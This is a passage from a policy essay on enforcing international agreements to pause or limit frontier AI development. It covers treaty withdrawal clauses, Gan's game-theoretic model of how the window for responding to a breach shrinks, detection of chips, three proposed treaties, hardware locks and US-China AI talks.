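Trade measures therefore attract other countries only once enough have joined. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it restricted, had ratified it. Members must also be willing to carry out the threat of a trade ban, although a ban usually hurts their own firms. The Montreal ban also stopped production from moving to countries outside the treaty, so members had their own reason to impose it. Every country has since joined the Montreal Protocol. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had no comparable penalty, and Canada left in 2012 with few consequences. But the ozone problem was also easier to solve, because industry found substitutes and the United States stood to gain from a phase-out even if it acted alone.

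Linking an AI agreement to trade might also make it more effective. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite research finding that treaties were more effective when they concerned trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms. They also describe a proposal for states that meet international safety standards to restrict trade in AI products with states that don't. This could persuade smaller countries that buy their chips and models abroad to join. The United States and China, whose participation matters most, would face less pressure because each has a huge market and its own AI industry.

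### What withdrawal clauses allow

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its "supreme interests". President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, citing possible attacks by terrorists and hostile states, and the treaty ended the following June. Members of Congress sued because he hadn't asked for Congress's approval, but a court dismissed the case. The day after the treaty ended, Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement to cut nuclear weapons.

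The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, had a similar clause. In February 2019 the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile and gave notice that it would withdraw. The treaty ended in August, and 16 days later the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

These clauses let the country that wanted to leave judge whether its supreme interests were at stake, but they did give the other side some warning. Six months was plenty in 2002, because the United States needed about two more years to install its first new interceptors. It might not be enough for AI, since a country that already has the chips could begin a forbidden training run on the day its notice expires. A country may also dispute how much notice it must give. In 1993, North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it would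 leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal with one day left. When it announced its withdrawal again in 2003, it claimed that it had to wait only one more day.

Three research institutes and several campaign groups have drafted AI treaties, and the most detailed draft includes terms meant to make leaving harder. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) keep the phrase about supreme interests but require 12 months' notice. During that year the departing state must hand over or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. They say they found no ready precedent for these terms. A government that is leaving in order to race has little reason to comply, so the requirement would probably be most useful as a warning to other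 states, which would know to expect a race if the chips were still running six months after the notice.

### Why a paused leader stays ahead

Other states need time to act on such an alarm. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time they would have if one country secretly broke an agreement to pause frontier AI. Its numbers come from the same AI Futures Project scenario as Gan's work on risk ceilings.

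The model has a leader and a follower. Each month the follower advances by *a* through its own research, and also closes a share *δ* of the gap *G* by learning from the leader's work, which Gan calls diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

*T* = (1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

months. This is longer than the follower's original lag, because there is less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes. Eventually the follower has to rely on its own slower research. If diffusion supplies about 80 per cent of its progress at the start, a follower that is six months behind needs about 12 months to catch up.

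A country could therefore pause alone for a while, but in Gan's example the follower overtakes it after 12 months. Slowing down alone can make the world less safe. One limit on monthly risk reduces the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent when there is no rival. With a rival racing at full speed, the same limit raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent. The limit slows the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous, which gives an unrestrained follower time to reach the same stage.

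A pause by both countries reduces the risk more. If they stop for 24 months and continue safety research, the global chance of catastrophe falls from 80 to 7 per cent. But this assumes that the first country to finish developing its AI can end the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, the pause only reduces the chance from 99 to 79 per cent.

### Why the response window shrinks

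The response window is the time a state has to act after another state secretly breaks an agreement. In Gan's model, it equals the time the follower needs to catch up, minus any time the leader needs to restart development. The window shrinks during a pause even if both countries comply and the gap in their abilities stays the same.

The time a follower would need to catch up with the leader by cheating gets shorter during a pause, because both countries keep adding chips. In the example, computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts in the second year of a pause has far more of it than one that starts on the first day. After 12 months of honest compliance, catch-up time has fallen from 12 months to 8.61. Inspectors who need ten months to find a breach would have been fast enough at the start, but would now find it after the follower had overtaken the leader.

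More frequent monitoring could make up for the lost time, but it costs money and may eventually cost more than the agreement is worth. To find out when, Gan gives each country a payoff for each outcome:

- 2.5 if both countries pause
- 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other country doesn't respond in time
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while the other advances

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Suppose that monitoring would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month. The chance of finding it within a response window of *w* months is then 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

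1.0 + 2.2*e*^(−*mw*) ≤ 2.5,

which means that *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. A shorter window requires more monitoring.

The other condition is that both countries still want the agreement. Pausing together gives each country a payoff 1.5 higher than racing does, and monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, so they will accept no more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

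| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs | Does cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

Catch-up time falls to the length of the critical window at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

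The monitoring in the table deters a government that weighs its chances, but a country that cheated anyway would have about a 68 per cent chance of not being discovered in time. A government that wanted to be reasonably sure of catching a reckless rival would need much more monitoring, and the agreement would end sooner.

### What changes the end date

Small changes to the assumptions move the end date a long way.

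| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| A country needs two months to restart development | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |
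| The countries are equal, and a breakout must gain what now takes 12 months | 12.4 |

When monitoring costs half as much, the critical window is only 3.45 months. The model then covers the period up to month 31.8, because a secret programme that started later couldn't catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended. Shared safety research helps by making cooperation safer, so each country has less to gain from cheating and is willing to pay more for monitoring.

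The results for similar rivals are discouraging because the United States and China may be close in AI capability. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That is shorter than Gan's critical window, so an agreement could not start at the original monitoring cost.

Month 18.9 comes from payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration, so it is not a forecast. Gan says that no evidence guides the values countries place on survival and control. Gan also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss. In the same example, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first, so cheating is decisive only if the follower can exploit a temporary lead.

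The model also leaves out renegotiation and domestic politics. Two governments that saw the time left to respond shrinking could agree to end the pause early or pay for better inspections. Companies might lobby against the pause, and an election could bring in a government that valued it less. Gan thinks that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, and that false alarms could make it harder. The general result depends less on the values assumed in the model. If chips keep accumulating during a pause, inspections that are good enough in the first year may not be in the third, so negotiators should agree at the start on how to tighten them, and could also limit the growth in computing power.

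### How three proposals would catch a breach

Any of these agreements would depend on finding and controlling AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the inspectors' work into three tasks: preventing misuse of chips already under control, bringing newly made chips under control, and finding hidden chips.

The first two tasks look manageable. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored data centre is doing, they can have its power cut off. New chips are fairly easy to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Finding hidden chips is harder. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Sales records help too. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million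 of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but not necessarily to the buildings that housed them.

Detection also gets harder with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a project that needed 10,000 chips would need about 370, which could fit in an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect detection to fail before the other two tasks do. They assess only whether the methods are technically feasible, not whether governments would accept them.

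The table applies their three tasks to three proposals. Plan A is an AI Futures Project scenario, described here using Gan's summary. Scholefield and colleagues, including Barten, proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

| | Plan A | Draft superintelligence agreement | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | The United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040 | No training above 10^24 operations, and no research that advances towards superintelligence | States must pause development of a model if safety institutes find its risk unacceptable |
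| Chips under control | Training only in audited data centres | Inspectors in data centres, at first with continuous access | Audits of models, and reports from cloud companies on their customers |
| New chips | Inspectors count chips | Tracking from the factory, and export controls | Reports of sales, customs data and financial records |
| Hidden chips | Transparent research might expose a secret project | Intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice | Remote monitoring of buildings and energy use, and inspections |
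| Response to a breach | The other country resumes development, in Gan's analysis | Sanctions, loss of chips and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes | Each state enforces the pause itself, with no set penalty if it doesn't |

The draft superintelligence agreement has by far the most detailed enforcement terms. A state must answer a complaint within five days and open a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it. That decision is the weak point because it requires consensus on an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own sites, much as EU finance ministers could protect each other from fines. Each would still have its intelligence services, and the draft lets a state act alone against a serious threat. It also commits the parties not to treat a justified strike on a data centre as aggression,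 though a nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise if the data centre were its own.

The draft also covers any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Satellites reliably find only sites about 600 times that size, so enforcement for smaller sites would depend heavily on sales records and informants.

Scher and colleagues think their agreement would withstand short-term pressure to relax it, because amendments need the Council's consensus. The consensus rule protects the limit if either leading country wants to keep it. If both want to relax it, the other members can only make recommendations. The two countries would then be like the firm and its workers in Dewatripont's example, who could cancel their contract whenever both wanted to.

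The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is more flexible because it stops only models that the safety institutes judge too dangerous, but this makes it rely on bodies that governments control. If the American centre reports informally to the White House, as former officials say, China would have little reason to trust its judgement of an American model. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce such suspicion, but they leave enforcement to each state.

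### From limits on development to limits on deployment

All three proposals mainly limit development, and only some of their methods would work for deployment. A public release is much easier to detect than a secret training run, because foreign officials can open an account and test the model themselves. Trade measures would also work well for deployment. Countries could refuse to buy AI services from a state that allowed untested models onto the market, and the developers would lose customers as soon as the ban took effect.

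Secret use would be harder to police than secret training. An army or a company can run a finished model for a small group of users with far fewer chips than training required, so a smaller number of hidden chips would be a serious problem. Inspectors would also need to know which model was running and what it was doing. Scher and colleagues warn that controls on running models would be more invasive than the controls they propose for training.

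If a country breaks a limit on deployment, other governments might have almost no time to respond, because the country may already have the model. A country that breaks a pause in development still has to build a better one. The time left to respond would depend on how quickly the country gained an advantage from using the model. Other governments might have years if the model slowly made factories more productive, but only hours if it could disable their computer networks. An agreement between states is therefore more promising for commercial releases than for secret military use.

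### Removing the option

Because penalties depend on detecting violations, some proposals would instead remove a government's ability to cheat, through the foreclosure guarantees that Patell and Guest describe. Scher and colleagues mention several possible forms but leave them out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. They could also build chips that stop working unless several countries regularly renew a licence, or move important data centres to a third country, a variant of the escrow idea described earlier.

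A licence could solve much of the problem with withdrawal clauses. A government that left the agreement would lose its computing power when the licence ran out, without a vote, a lawsuit or a military strike. But nobody has yet shown how to make such a system safe and reliable:

- A rival could threaten to shut down the chips during an unrelated dispute, when hospitals and banks might depend on them. Hackers could try to do the same.
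- The country that has the chips can study them for years and may learn to bypass the lock.
- Scholefield and colleagues note that hardware controls need more research, and that countries might have to modify or replace the chips they already own.
- Hidden chips would have no lock, so the countries would still need to find them.

Licences that lasted 30 days would make sudden blackmail less dangerous, because a country would have a month to negotiate before its chips stopped. They would also give a country that broke the agreement another month of computing, which is a real drawback when the response window is only six months long.

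Deployment is harder to block in advance than training. A government can delete a dangerous model in front of foreign inspectors, but it can't prove that it hasn't kept a copy. It could train a model to refuse military tasks, but its rival would have to trust that nobody would later retrain the model. A lock on the chips would still work, but only if it could distinguish forbidden uses from permitted ones.

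### The argument that racing defeats itself

Some writers think an agreement would need little enforcement because no country can gain from a race. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the beliefs that make superintelligence seem worth racing for are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give one country overwhelming power, rivals might start a war to prevent that. A rushed project would also be more likely to lose control of its AI. They conclude that states face a trust problem, since each would prefer to hold back if it expected the others to.

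In Gan's payoffs, a country that secretly advances alone gets 3.2 because it accepts only a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. If it believed the chance was above 34 per cent, advancing alone would be worth less than the 2.5 it gets from a joint pause, and it would keep the agreement even if nobody was watching. It would still race if it expected its rival to race, so the two countries would need reassurance but not much deterrence.

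This argument is persuasive only if both governments see the danger and each knows that the other does. A leader who thinks his own engineers are unusually careful may put the risk at 5 per cent and cheat. Scher and colleagues also think everybody would lose a race, and call the incentives to cheat illusory. They propose inspections anyway, because each country may fear that its rival hasn't understood this.

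A high risk of catastrophe also weakens the threat to punish cheating by restarting development. When Gan uses the scenario's estimate of an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating, so its threat deters nobody at first. The threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and cooperation then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If racing is that dangerous, an agreement needs a punishment other than more racing, such as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban.

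### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have agreed to talk but have not agreed on any limit that these methods could enforce. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The governments planned their next exchange for November at the latest.

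In November Trump and Xi reached a further, oral understanding that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Neither government mentioned it in its written statements. Trump and Xi may well have agreed, but without a text nobody can tell whether a person must approve every strike or only the general plan, and China could later deny having promised anything. By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, the White House put it in writing.

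Scher and colleagues imagine reaching their agreement in six stages. The second includes secure communication between senior officials, yearly confidential reports on the most important AI systems, and advance notice of large training runs and deployments. Advance notice of major deployments would be a modest next step for the dialogue, since governments would not have to let in inspectors.

The incident channel could help if one country's AI agents attacked computers in the other, because officials could explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But it works only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.
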